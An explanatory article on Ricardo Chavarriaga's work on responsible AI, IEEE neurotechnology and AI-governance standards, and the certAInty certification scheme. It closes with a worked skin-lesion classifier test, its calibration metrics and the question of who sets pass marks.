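# Ricardo Chavarriaga on responsible AI and the role of technical standards

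## Chavarriaga's work and what responsible AI means in it

Ricardo Chavarriaga is an engineer and computational neuroscientist who leads the Responsible AI Innovation group at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, Switzerland. He uses the term "responsible AI" for the practices by which an organisation keeps an AI system trustworthy, lawful and in line with what society expects. Much of his work concerns technical standards as a means to that end. These are published documents that set out terms, requirements or methods agreed by experts. He came to both subjects from brain research, and he still takes many of his examples from devices that read brain signals.

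### From brain-machine interfaces to AI governance

Chavarriaga grew up in Colombia and studied electronics engineering in Cali. He told the Carnegie Council (2022) in a podcast interview that a scholarship then brought him to Switzerland to work on artificial neural networks, and that he found he could study biological ones there too. His university profile, ZHAW's *Dr. Ricardo Chavarriaga*, lists a 2005 doctorate in computational neuroscience from EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He then spent three years at the Idiap Research Institute and more than ten as a research scientist at EPFL, where he worked at the Center for Neuroprosthetics.

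Computational neuroscientists build mathematical and computer models of the brain. Chavarriaga's speciality was the brain-machine interface, which lets a person control a device without using their muscles. Sensors in the brain or on the scalp record its activity, and a machine-learning model extracts an intention from the recording and turns it into a command to a wheelchair, a robotic arm or a program that writes text. To train the model, researchers may ask someone to try to move the right hand a few hundred times and then the left. The method is limited because the signals change when the person is tired or loses motivation.

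One line of his research tried to get round this by using the brain's response to mistakes. The brain produces a recognisable signal when people notice they have pressed the wrong key, and a very similar one when they watch a robot make a mistake. A robot that receives this signal can learn what its user does not want. Chavarriaga described trials with a robot picking up a cup and with a semi-autonomous car, and said both were still far from real-life use.

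Chavarriaga turned towards governance because, over the years, he saw the algorithms improve while very few interfaces reached the people who needed them. Looking for the obstacles led him to standards. Since April 2017 he has chaired a group on neurotechnologies at the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

Chavarriaga moved to ZHAW in January 2020. In ZHAW's *The brain as a code machine* (2021), he explained that he wanted a place where he could promote "efficient and responsible technology transfer", and that an applied university with industrial partners suited him. The post came with a second role as head of the Swiss office of CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that began in 2018 and aims to make European AI research strong and "human-centred". The confederation changed its acronym to CAIRNE in October 2024, according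 to the German research centre L3S. Chavarriaga also co-founded the Swiss Centre for Responsible AI, which brings together research, industry and politics and began work in autumn 2025, according to DIZH's *Launch of the Swiss Center for Responsible AI* (2025). His group's projects, listed in ZHAW's *Responsible AI Innovation*, range from data governance for brain research to certAInty, a scheme for certifying AI systems.

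### Responsible AI and responsible innovation

Chavarriaga defines responsible AI in *Responsible AI als Chance für Schweizer KMU* (2026), an article he signed in KMU-Magazin for small and medium-sized Swiss firms. The English version, *Responsible AI*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes it as a set of practices that run through the development, deployment and operation of an AI system and make the system trustworthy and able to meet "both legal and societal expectations". The German version refers to societal values (*gesellschaftliche Werte*) instead of expectations, which is a somewhat harder test because people may expect very little of a product.

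The practices cover how a firm governs itself and how its engineers write and run software, and Chavarriaga stresses that they go far beyond ethics audits. To govern a system, the firm works out what it has to do, manages the risks and checks compliance, using methods that turn trustworthiness into measurable indicators. Engineers can build those indicators into development with MLOps, the practices for versioning, testing, deploying and monitoring machine-learning models. They can then optimise the system for trustworthiness as well as performance.

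An AI system might, for example, check photographs of skin for moles that may be cancerous. An ethics audit might examine the system once, before a hospital buys it. Under Chavarriaga's definition, the developers would also measure how often each new version misses a melanoma on dark skin and on light skin, and someone in the firm would have the authority to hold back a version that did worse on either.

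Chavarriaga gives small firms four questions to start with, rather than a rulebook: what problem the AI should solve, which data it uses, who is responsible for it, and how they will check its quality, safety and benefit. The third question is awkward for the skin system, because the developer, the hospital and the doctor who reads the result could each say that one of the others is responsible.

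The definition does not specify which values count. *Shaping AI responsibly*, from his university, ZHAW, is broader and includes the energy consumption of data centres and the influence of recommendation algorithms on political debate. A firm would not find either of these by testing its product for accuracy.

On his website, Chavarriaga describes a related approach, responsible research and innovation (RRI), which he recommends for emerging technologies in general. It begins earlier than the definition for small firms, with developers asking whether a proposed solution is morally justified and proportionate. The known risks and benefits should guide their decision to develop or release it, and they should address its ethical, legal and social implications proactively. Because some risks appear only when customers use a technology, developers should keep monitoring its effects after release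 and be ready to mitigate them.

Chavarriaga also argues that consumers should regard such products as still in development, with both known and unknown risks. He says the law should protect consumers and make clear who is liable if an unknown risk materialises.

The test of justification matters because it can lead to the conclusion that a system should not be built. The definition of responsible AI assumes there is a system and concerns how to keep it trustworthy, although the first of the four questions partly retains the earlier test. A skin-reading system might be easy to justify in a region without dermatologists, where the alternative is no examination. The same software would be harder to justify as a phone app that tells people they don't need to see a doctor.

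Chavarriaga uses his own experience to show why ethics needs attention early. He wears dreadlocks, and the standard sensors for electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity from the scalp, do not work well with them. In more than 15 years of research, he could not try most of the systems in his field. He first treated this as a funny story but later came to see it as "a complete blind spot", because a device sold to support well-being would exclude part of the population, and hairstyle can be a factor in the unequal treatment of people of colour, particularly women. Consulting a wider range of prospective users would have revealed the problem while developers were still choosing the sensor.

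Chavarriaga told the Carnegie Council that raising ethical questions early does not necessarily slow innovation, since a team that has dealt with them during design will find the step from research to product more straightforward. He concedes part of the objection from people who think it does, and says the level of detail should rise gradually so that researchers do not carry a heavy burden while they still know little about what they are making. His claim that early attention saves time overall is a judgement from experience. The dreadlocks example shows convincingly that late attention can miss something important, but it does not show that early attention saves time.

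The need for monitoring after release is easier to show with examples from his field. Electrodes that reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease can also cause anxiety. When the maker of a retinal implant ran into financial trouble, patients faced losing the use of devices already in their eyes, a risk that no test of the implant's accuracy would have uncovered.

### What the 2021 interview says about testing

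Chavarriaga applied the same concern to AI in a short ZHAW interview, *How much do Swiss politicians know about Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). In October 2020, he and other experts had briefed the security commission of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, on new technologies and the difficulty of validating them. In June 2021, the commission accepted a request for a report on autonomous weapons and military AI.

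Politicians, he said, know about as much about AI as the general public, and tend to see it as either the solution to every problem or the road to dystopia. Both groups also misjudge how thoroughly AI systems have been validated. News of a breakthrough seldom makes clear how mature or well tested the technology is, so people underestimate the time and money that a useful product still needs. Many systems that impress at an early stage disappoint once researchers test them in conditions closer to real use. The skin-reading system could fail in this way if its developers had trained and tested it on sharp photographs from a specialist clinic and patients then sent in blurred ones from their phones.

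Chavarriaga said in the interview that AI systems tend to perform very well only in a specific task and context. This remark is now dated, because single general-purpose models handle a wide range of tasks. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, reports that the main advances in generative AI over the past five years came from building systems with ever more computing power and data.

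His point about validation has held up better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used tests for AI models, which found that the share of invalid questions ranged from 2 per cent in one mathematics test to 42 per cent in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The report also raises the possibility that a high rank on a popular leaderboard partly reflects adaptation to that leaderboard. This is evidence that published scores can mislead, but only testing a system in a hospital can show whether it fails there.

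In 2022, Chavarriaga argued that an interface and its user form a loop, so testing the algorithm alone is not enough. Makers of medical devices have to run clinical trials, which are more complete tests. There is much less evidence that consumer devices promising better attention or mindfulness have any effect in daily life. He worries less about machines that can read minds than about people believing that they can, because misplaced trust creates a market for products that do not work, and the eventual disappointment could damage useful ones. He also saw the lack of an agreed way to measure these devices' performance as a practical obstacle to oversight.

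Chavarriaga thinks experts add to the confusion when they seem too sure. Perhaps the biggest misperception he named in the ZHAW interview is that AI experts fully understand how their systems work and how they evolve in contact with people or other AI systems. He wants experts to begin by admitting the uncertainty, and governments to take advice from independent people of different backgrounds. A year later, however, he acknowledged that audiences may think someone who discusses alternative scenarios lacks confidence or expertise.

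### Principles, laws, standards and certificates

If people misjudge how well an AI system works, and experts cannot simply vouch for it, then the claim that it is "trustworthy" needs evidence that an outsider can examine. Several instruments each meet part of this need.

An ethical principle states an aim. The maker of the skin-reading system might adopt the principle that its products should be reliable. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it would be very hard to check whether the products met it. Sandro Brawand makes this point in SATW's *Why we trust a lift, but not yet an AI*, calling words such as "safe" and "fair" too vague for practical application.

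A law could require medical AI to be accurate enough for its purpose, and a firm that ignored the requirement would face legal consequences. But legislators cannot work out in detail what accuracy means for every technology and every use. Brawand asks whether 95 per cent accuracy is enough for a system that detects diseases. That figure alone is not enough to judge a system by, because if 50 of 1,000 photographs show a melanoma, a program that labels every photograph harmless is 95 per cent accurate but misses every cancer.

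A technical standard supplies the missing detail. For the skin system, it could specify which photographs developers must use for testing, require them to report missed cancers and false alarms separately, with both broken down by skin colour, and set out how they must document the results. A hospital can then compare the figures from two manufacturers that follow the standard. SATW explains that standards are harder to write for AI than for lifts because a component either bears a given load or does not, while an AI system's results are only probable and depend on its data and on where people use it.

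Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it, for instance when a hospital will buy only from suppliers that comply. A law can also reward those who follow a standard without requiring them to, as the European Union's AI Act does.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or system meets requirements set by a law, a standard or another source. The manufacturer of the skin system may run the tests and compile the documents itself, or an outside body may carry out the assessment. Certification requires an independent body to examine the evidence and state in writing that the system, or the process or organisation behind it, meets the requirements. The certifier follows a certification scheme, which sets the requirements, what counts as evidence and how the decision is made.

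A certificate is therefore only as informative as the requirements behind it. If the standard only requires the manufacturer to document how often the system misses a melanoma, a certifier can truthfully confirm that the documentation is complete even if the system misses far too many. The certificate is evidence of patients' safety only if someone has already decided how many missed cancers are too many. SATW acknowledges that standards do not answer every ethical question and do not by themselves make an AI system safe or fair.

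## The case for standards and the IEEE groups behind it

Chavarriaga's case for standards began with the practical problem that the parts of a brain-machine interface often come from different makers and do not fit together. In *Standards for Neurotechnology*, a page on his website, he writes that the lack of specific standards hinders interoperability, the ability of equipment and data from different sources to work together. It also makes it harder for new devices to comply with regulation and reach a wide market. Beyond these engineering and commercial reasons, he and his co-authors developed the claim over several papers that standards also make the technology more responsible.

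### From a workshop to a roadmap

In 2016, speakers from universities, companies and the US National Institutes of Health spent a day discussing the problem at an IEEE conference. Chavarriaga, Carey and colleagues reported the conclusions in a 2017 opinion piece. Participants wanted to start with a common vocabulary, because terms differed between research fields. They also saw a need for new data formats, since existing ones could not properly record the loop between a device and its user. They wanted systems to be modular, so that a laboratory could replace a sensor without rebuilding everything that depends on it.

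Some participants thought that consumer devices should meet the same standards as clinical ones wherever possible, because larger production runs would lower the price of clinical equipment. By 2020, the IEEE group that Chavarriaga chairs was recommending much the same for sensors, though its reason was that people had begun to use data from consumer devices for health purposes.

The group published its *Standards Roadmap* in February 2020, and Chavarriaga, Soman and colleagues (2020) summarised it three months later. They divided the field into five areas.

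| Area | What already existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Standards for several widely used types | A standard way to synchronise timing between systems |
| Devices that carry out commands | A standard vocabulary for prostheses and orthoses (braces) | Clear terms for controlling them with brain signals, and standards for sending data to them |
| Data | Many separate file formats and software frameworks | Common formats, and adequate standards for privacy and security |
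| User needs | General standards for designing usable products | Standards that apply those methods to brain-machine interfaces |
| Performance | Many measures from machine learning and information theory | Agreed tests of the whole system in its intended use |

The group made safety, security and privacy top priorities for new standards. It also wanted to teach developers about the benefits of standards and to involve clinicians, regulators and end users in drafting them. Beck, Chantre and colleagues (2023), four undergraduates whose project Chavarriaga sponsored, built a searchable database of more than 50 standards because professionals had trouble accessing them. Their paper, *Developing a Web-Based Neurotechnology Standards Dashboard*, cites the roadmap's eighth recommendation, that standards must be easy to update because the technology's development is so uncertain.

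Three groups then set out to write standards on terminology, the reporting of research and the safety of microwave imaging. IEEE (2024) published the imaging standard as IEEE 2725.1-2024, which covers devices that send low-level radio-frequency energy into the head.

### From comparable evidence to responsible development

*Integrating innovation* (McKinney, de Neeling and colleagues, 2023), a handbook chapter by four authors including Chavarriaga, extended the argument from brain-machine interfaces to wearables and robots. The chapter starts from the problem that devices, data and uses vary so much that researchers cannot easily pool what they learn. Common protocols make equipment and data compatible, which speeds up research and improves safety and quality. Standards that all parties agree on can also align their incentives, and so promote "beneficial development and ethical governance".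 The chapter also discusses the qualities a standard needs to succeed and how committees reach consensus, and its neurotechnology case studies show continuing difficulties alongside the benefits.

The gaps in the roadmap make the diversity hard to dispute, and that diversity makes devices difficult to compare. Suppose one laboratory reports that its interface identifies the user's choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, and another reports 70 per cent, but the first user was choosing between two options and the second among 26 letters. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on the first device and about 4 per cent on the second. By a common measure from information theory, which assumes that errors fall evenly on the wrong options, the second device conveys more than four times as much information per choice, at about 2.43 bits compared with 0.53.

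Even that comparison fails if one laboratory tested its interface with live users and the other ran its software on old recordings, where no user could react to a mistake. In 2020, Chavarriaga and colleagues therefore called for separate measures of signal quality and system performance, each under well-specified conditions. They also called for tests of the complete system with the user in the loop.

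The reporting group, P2794 (the "P" marks an IEEE standards project), is working on part of this. Eiber and colleagues (2021) summarised its first recommendations in *Preliminary Minimum Reporting Requirements for In-Vivo Neural Interface Research* and argued that the lack of standards limits transparency and reproducibility in a literature that doubles every 4.2 years. The IEEE ranks transparent and reproducible studies as the group's direct aim, common methods as an indirect aim, and better clinical results as an aim further downstream. This ranking is a fair guide to how much a reporting standard can achieve, because a standard can help a hospital discover that a device performs badly, but someone still has to decide not to buy it.

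The claim about incentives is less certain. A hospital gains from a common data format because it can change suppliers, but a supplier with many customers may prefer a format that makes leaving difficult. Suppliers can still agree on a shared format if they expect it to enlarge the market for all of them. But the roadmap group thought developers still needed educating about the benefits of standards, which suggests that many did not yet see standards as in their own interest. Rival standards can make this problem worse. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, considers it an open question whether competing AI standards will create perverse incentives and opportunities for arbitrage, for instance if firms pick whichever standard is easiest to meet.

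### A common format for brain data

If laboratories, hospitals and headset makers adopted one format for brain data, patients could take their recordings to a new hospital, and researchers could combine small studies of a rare condition. If an implant maker went out of business, another company would have a better chance of reading the data from its devices. An insurer or employer who obtained the recordings would also find them easier to analyse.

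*Standardization of Neurotechnology for Brain-Machine Interfacing* (Chavarriaga, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes the work of the terminology group, P2731, on what a data file should contain so that software can process the signals automatically, without anyone having to look up the original paper. Including this information saves researchers time, but it also removes an obstacle for anyone who gets hold of the file without permission.

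Chavarriaga and his co-authors acknowledged this conflict in 2020. They wrote that current standards dealt inadequately with the privacy and security of brain data, and that both had to be weighed against "often-competing interests in data shareability and analyzability". They recommended building encryption into the formats. Encryption can keep out a thief, but it does not stop an authorised recipient from putting the data to a new use. For example, a headset company could still sell concentration scores to employers. To prevent that, someone has to decide which uses are acceptable and enforce the decision.

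Interoperability helps responsible and irresponsible users alike. According to IEEE SA's *Neurotechnologies for Brain-Machine Interfacing*, the group expects to affect markets ranging from rehabilitation to gaming and training for military applications. The argument for interoperability becomes an ethical one only with a further premise about what people should be allowed to do with the devices and the data. Chavarriaga and colleagues conceded this in 2021, writing that technological standards must complement broader ethical initiatives, including the IEEE's own neuroethics framework.

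Governments have begun to fill some of the gaps. Chavarriaga joined the Swiss delegation in the May 2025 negotiations on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology (ZHAW, *CAI contributes actively to the development of recommendations*). UNESCO adopted the recommendation that November. It defines "neural data" as a new category that needs protection, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech 'wild west'* (2025).

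### Standards that deal with ethics directly

The IEEE has also started to write standards about ethics itself. In a presentation on an IEEE society's work, Luiken (2024) defines a "socio-technical standard" as a technical standard that recognises how technology interacts with people, organisations, culture and the environment. IEEE 7000-2021 is an early example. According to In Compliance Magazine, it gives engineers a process for finding out what end users value, ranking those values and respecting them in the design.

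P7700 will apply this approach to neurotechnology. The ethicist and engineer Laura Cabrera chairs the working group, and Chavarriaga is vice-chair. IEEE SA's *Recommended Practice for the Responsible Design and Development of Neurotechnologies* describes a set of definitions and a method for assessing ethical and social considerations, using responsible research and innovation. In a 2024 account for the IEEE, Cabrera said that users would also get how-to guidance, criteria for evaluating each process, and case studies. Developers could mention compliance in grant applications, and regulators could use the document to check products entering the market.

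The IEEE approved the project in September 2022 and still listed it as in progress in October 2026. IEEE Brain's *IEEE Advances Responsible Neurotechnology Standard* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. It also describes a gap that P7700 is meant to address, which is that the rules for medical devices do not cover the brainwave-reading headbands and headphones sold to consumers.

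Developers of a brain-data format who followed P7700 would have to consider misuse before deciding what goes into the file. This improves on a purely technical standard, but a company could complete the assessment and still decide to sell the data, unless the final criteria prohibit selling it.

The IEEE's board took its work on AI governance further on 4 June 2026, when it approved IEEE 2863-2026, which began as P2863 (IEEE SA, 2026). The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. Under IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the governing body, such as a company's board, should consider and prioritise a set of principles, and then consider processes for putting them into effect. Case studies show how to resolve tensions between principles. This gives the board a clear role in establishing who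 is responsible for a system, which Chavarriaga asks small firms to do. However, because the standard is a recommended practice, organisations can depart from its advice.

In CertifAIEd, the IEEE's certification programme for the ethics of AI systems, trained assessors examine a system's transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Chavarriaga was the contact for the first assessor training in Switzerland, which his university, ZHAW, announced in *CAI offers training on ethical certification of AI systems*. Completing the training is only the first step towards becoming an authorised assessor. ZHAW's *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessor Training* advertised a course in May 2025 for 3,500 or 1,750 Swiss francs per person, and the university's training project ended that July.

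According to ZHAW's *Certification program for assessing ethics of Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, the certificate demonstrates an organisation's "effort" to offer a more trustworthy system. This is a weaker claim than saying the system is fair. After the first course, ZHAW reported that participants had discussed realistic cases and realised how hard it was to agree on a suitable solution. One course is limited evidence, but it suggests that two assessors could apply the same criteria to the same system and reach different conclusions.

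### Standardising a young technology

*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, an article on devices that stimulate the nervous system, supports standards as a way to lower costs and improve safety, although the technology is still evolving rapidly and there is no consensus on what functions a device should have. Engineers who still disagree about the best design may not want a committee to choose one for them. If a committee did so now, later inventors would have to persuade hospitals to buy equipment that did not work with what they already owned.

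The danger depends on what the standard specifies. If researchers must report what their electrodes are made of, they can still use any material, whereas a standard connector limits what they can build. Eiber and colleagues recommended minimal standards and wanted to preserve design freedom. The roadmap group's call for standard ways of sharing control between user and machine is riskier, because researchers arguably still need to work out how much of the steering a wheelchair should take over.

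Waiting also has risks. If nobody writes a formal standard, the market may produce a de facto one, as Luiken notes. That could be the largest supplier's format, and people outside the company would have no say in it.

Chavarriaga and his co-authors rely on revision to keep standards from holding the technology back, but the IEEE's timetable makes this hard to count on. IEEE 2863-2026 took more than six years from authorisation in February 2020 to approval, and AI chatbots became mass products in the meantime. P7700 will have taken more than four years if it appears on time. An approved IEEE standard can stay active for ten years without revision. That may matter little for a list of definitions, but a test for AI models could be out of date long before then.

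In his 2022 interview, Chavarriaga favoured ethical requirements that become more detailed as a technology matures. A similar approach to standards would start with vocabulary and reporting and specify designs later. He and his colleagues proposed something close to this in 2017.

### Who writes the standards

Frequent revision would not help people the committee never consulted. Wiarda, Giannelos and van de Kaa (2025), in *An editorial on responsible standardisation*, argue that standards can help align innovation with society if the process of writing them follows the principles of responsible innovation. This condition matters for Chavarriaga's argument because agreement within a committee may show little about the interests of people outside it.

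Chavarriaga and his co-authors accept this in principle, since they want end users to take part, but practice has been uneven. The group he chairs invites people from academia, industry and government. P2794 also seeks patient organisations and people who use neurotechnology, although participants may be non-voting members or observers. Cabrera said in 2024 that users would be well suited to P7700, but the members she described were engineers, lawyers, social scientists, ethicists and developers. The core members came from the United States, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Argentina and Japan. They are volunteers who meet monthly, which is easier for people whose employers pay for their time.

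ZHAW lists Chavarriaga as co-author, with Damian Eke and Bernd Stahl, of *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* (2025). Decolonial scholars study how inequalities of power and knowledge persist after colonial rule, and an impact assessment examines how a system affects people. A decoloniality impact assessment of a standard could include checking whose bodies, languages and institutions the drafters treated as normal.

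Some EEG sensors do not work well with Chavarriaga's dreadlocks. If a committee based a sensor standard on tests with short, straight hair, manufacturers could comply and still exclude him. A committee that included people with other kinds of hair would be more likely to notice the problem, and could require manufacturers to report which hair types their sensors work with.

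## How the certAInty scheme certifies an AI system

A standard can require manufacturers to report how well a product works for different people, but someone still has to check the report and decide whether the results are good enough. Chavarriaga worked on that task in certAInty, a project he led with Joanna Weng, also of ZHAW. In it, ZHAW and CertX, a certification company in Fribourg, wrote a scheme for certifying AI systems. The project ran from November 2022 to December 2024 with a budget of 753,657 Swiss francs, according to ZHAW's *certAInty*, and the Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse paid part of the cost.

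The team analysed 38 documents, including EU legislation, international standards and the European aviation safety agency's guidance on machine learning. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (May 2024), Denzel, Brunner and colleagues concluded that existing programmes, including the IEEE's CertifAIEd, describe processes in detail but are vague about how to test an AI system. The certAInty scheme mainly adds a link from each requirement to particular tests.

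### From a legal requirement to a certificate

The scheme starts from legal requirements, such as the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. The team turned these requirements into objectives that an applicant for a certificate must achieve. One objective is to define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. The maker of a system that checks skin for melanoma might choose the share of melanomas it detects and the share of harmless moles it wrongly flags.

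The applicant shows that it has met an objective through means of compliance, which can be processes, documents or technical tests. The performance objective has three means of compliance. The applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, states what results it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justifies its choice of metrics. It then tests the system and compares the results with its goals. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues identified more than 55 metrics and 95 methods for assessing reliability alone. They selected 35 metrics and 50 methods to try out, partly based on how much computing they required.

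The applicant also classifies its system as minimal, limited or high risk, and the certifier checks the classification, according to the published version of *AI Assessment in Practice*. The certifier copies a master list of objectives in the project-management program Jira, adapts the copy to the customer and assesses the system against each means of compliance. A 2025 project poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, *certAInty*, shows a certificate as the last step.

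That final decision is the least developed part of the process. Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Assessment in Practice*, presented at a 2024 symposium, that many assessment frameworks lack an accepted way to combine different risks. If a skin system were accurate but its results were hard to explain, the certifier would have to judge how much that difficulty mattered.

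Published counts of the scheme's objectives and means of compliance differ. In May 2024, Denzel and colleagues reported more than 230 objectives and about 250 means of compliance. The figures in the symposium paper add up to 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, and the paper gives lower numbers of objectives for the first version.

| Aspect | First version: objectives | First version: means | Later version: objectives | Later version: means |
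|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | – | – | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | – | – | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 100 | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 44 | 156 | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | – | – | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | – | – | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 73 | 256 | 139 | 260 |

The first version's 256 means of compliance fit "about 250", but its 73 objectives are far fewer than 230. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The team may have merged overlapping objectives, as the fall from 44 to 36 under reliability suggests, or counted them differently in May. The number of objectives is a poor measure of how strict the scheme is. Human oversight has the most objectives but only about one means of compliance for each, compared with nearly three for reliability.

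### Human oversight and the range of inputs

To assess human oversight, the certifier needs to know how much the system does by itself. The scheme distinguishes four levels:

- **Human control:** the AI is only a tool, and a person makes every decision. A doctor might use the skin system to highlight irregular borders.
- **Human in the loop:** the AI works partly by itself, but a person has to confirm its results or intervene. The skin system could propose a diagnosis for the doctor to approve.
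- **Human on the loop:** the AI works almost independently while a person monitors it and occasionally overrides it. The system could tell most patients that their moles are harmless, with a doctor watching for problems.
- **Human out of the loop:** the AI deals even with unexpected situations, and people are involved only in setting it up.

The level describes the doctor's formal role, but a doctor who has ten seconds to approve each diagnosis may catch few mistakes. The scheme therefore has objectives for preserving people's ability to make decisions, although it is difficult to test whether a system meets them. Billeter, Denzel and colleagues (2024) wrote in *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI* that they knew of no metrics for human control.

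Reliability is easier to measure if the applicant first defines the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work safely and accurately. The idea comes from the car industry, where a self-driving car's domain might be motorways in clear weather. Developers use the domain to divide inputs into three cases. In the regular case, disturbances are small and expected, such as slight camera noise. The robustness case covers deliberate attempts to fool the model and larger disturbances, such as bad lighting. Out-of-domain inputs are those the system was not designed to handle, such as a photograph of a tattoo. A good system should classify inputs correctly in the first two cases, but detect out-of-domain inputs and decline to diagnose them.

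The scope of a certificate depends on where the applicant draws these boundaries. If the manufacturer limits the domain to sharp images from a specialist clinic, the system can be certified without having to handle blurred phone photographs. The certificate would be accurate, but it would mislead a patient who did not know that phone photographs were excluded.

### The skin-lesion test

Denzel and colleagues demonstrated part of the scheme on a small image classifier that they trained on ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images in nine diagnostic categories. The images were taken with dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments that doctors use to examine skin. The researchers then worked through six objectives.

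| Objective | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Identify the stakeholders | Physicians and the developer |
| Define criteria for transparency | Explanations of single results for both, and of the whole model for the developer |
| Choose methods of explanation | SHAP and class activation maximisation |
| Define performance metrics | Accuracy and cross-entropy loss, a measure used in training |
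| Verify the model within its operational design domain | Tests with camera noise, changes in brightness, and both together |
| Define metrics for uncertainty | Expected calibration error and the Brier score |

SHAP gives each part of an image a positive value if it supported the model's result and a negative one if it counted against it. A doctor can see from the map of these values whether the model responded to the lesion or to something irrelevant, such as a ruler beside it. For one melanoma, the researchers found that the map broadly agreed with the signs doctors look for, including an irregular shape and border. Class activation maximisation produces an image that triggers the model's strongest response for a given category. The researchers could use it to tell a properly trained model from a badly configured one.

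The researchers did not include patients among the stakeholders because they reasoned that only physicians might need the model's decisions explained. The later version of the scheme has transparency objectives for people affected by a system, so a certifier using it would have grounds to object to leaving patients out.

For the reliability tests, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations on every test image at each level of disturbance. They published these examples:

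| Disturbance | Mean accuracy (95% interval) | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.05 | 71.3% ± 13 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 69.7% ± 21 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brightness, +0.1 | 72.6% ± 7 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Brightness, +0.2 | 71.1% ± 15 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Both, lower levels | 69.1% ± 29 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Both, higher levels | 67.5% ± 35 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Mean accuracy falls by only about five percentage points from the best row to the worst, but the interval becomes five times as wide. The model therefore becomes much less predictable, which the averages alone don't show. The last interval is a rough guide at best, since it runs from 32.5 to 102.5 per cent and accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

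### Measuring calibration

The last two columns concern the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 90 per cent. Calibration matters to a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, because an overconfident model makes a doubtful result look reliable.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence. They take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

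ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

Here N is the total number of predictions, nₘ the number in group m, aₘ the share of them that are correct and cₘ their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90 per cent confidence, of which 80 per cent are correct, and 40 at 60 per cent confidence, of which 60 per cent are correct. The first group has a gap of 0.10 and the second has none:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

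By this measure, confidence and accuracy in the skin-lesion test differed by an average of 9 percentage points in the best row and 21 in the worst.

The Brier score looks at each prediction separately. Testers compare the probability the model gave to every category with what turned out to be true:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

In this formula, pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gave to category k for image i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. If a model with two categories gives melanoma a probability of 90 per cent and the lesion is a melanoma, the image contributes 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the lesion is harmless, it contributes 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, so a confident mistake raises the score sharply. A model scores zero only if it is both certain and correct every time. This is a stricter condition than perfect calibration, although Denzel and colleagues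 describe a score of zero as the best possible calibration.

A low calibration error can also hide a serious fault. A model might make 100 predictions at 90 per cent confidence, half on dark skin and half on light skin. If 40 of the 50 on dark skin and all 50 on light skin are correct, overall accuracy is 90 per cent and the calibration error is zero, but the model is overconfident on dark skin, where its accuracy is only 80 per cent. Testers would find this fault only by calculating the error for each group.

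### Who sets the pass mark

Denzel and colleagues published no pass mark for the skin-lesion test and no accuracy figure for undisturbed images to compare with the table, so a certifier could not decide from these results whether to certify the system. They were demonstrating a procedure, not trying to build the best possible classifier. Accuracy is also a weak metric here because, as the researchers acknowledge, some diagnoses are much more common than others in their data.

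To test a model that finds vehicles on construction sites, Billeter and colleagues assembled 12,963 public images of seven kinds of vehicle. They set a target of more than 90 per cent average precision, meaning that over 90 per cent of the model's detections should be correct, but called the figure arbitrary. They trained the model until it passed the target on the validation data, but on the separate test data its precision averaged only about 87 per cent across the seven classes. It also found only 59 per cent of the mobile cranes and 62 per cent of the dump trucks. On a real site, missing a crane could be more dangerous than mistaking a pile of earth for one, so they should arguably have also set a target for recall, the share of vehicles found.

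The researchers then added simulated blur, noise, fog, snow, rain, dust and sand to the images. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they combined disturbances, and they concluded that the next step was to set target ranges for such conditions. Under the scheme, the applicant sets these ranges. A manufacturer has a reason to choose targets it can reach, so the certificate protects users only if the certifier is willing to reject targets that are too low.

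### Certification, trust and adoption

When ZHAW announced the scheme, Chavarriaga said that certification by an accredited body "builds trust, accelerates adoption, and enables use in critical applications". The announcement gives no evidence for this. His claim is about how buyers and users behave, so the project's published tests, which measured how models perform under noise and weather, cannot support it either.

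Researchers could test the claim about trust by offering hospitals the same skin system with and without a certificate. They would also need to check whether certified systems make fewer mistakes in use. If they do not, any extra trust is misplaced. Chavarriaga fears the same problem in the market for brain-reading devices.

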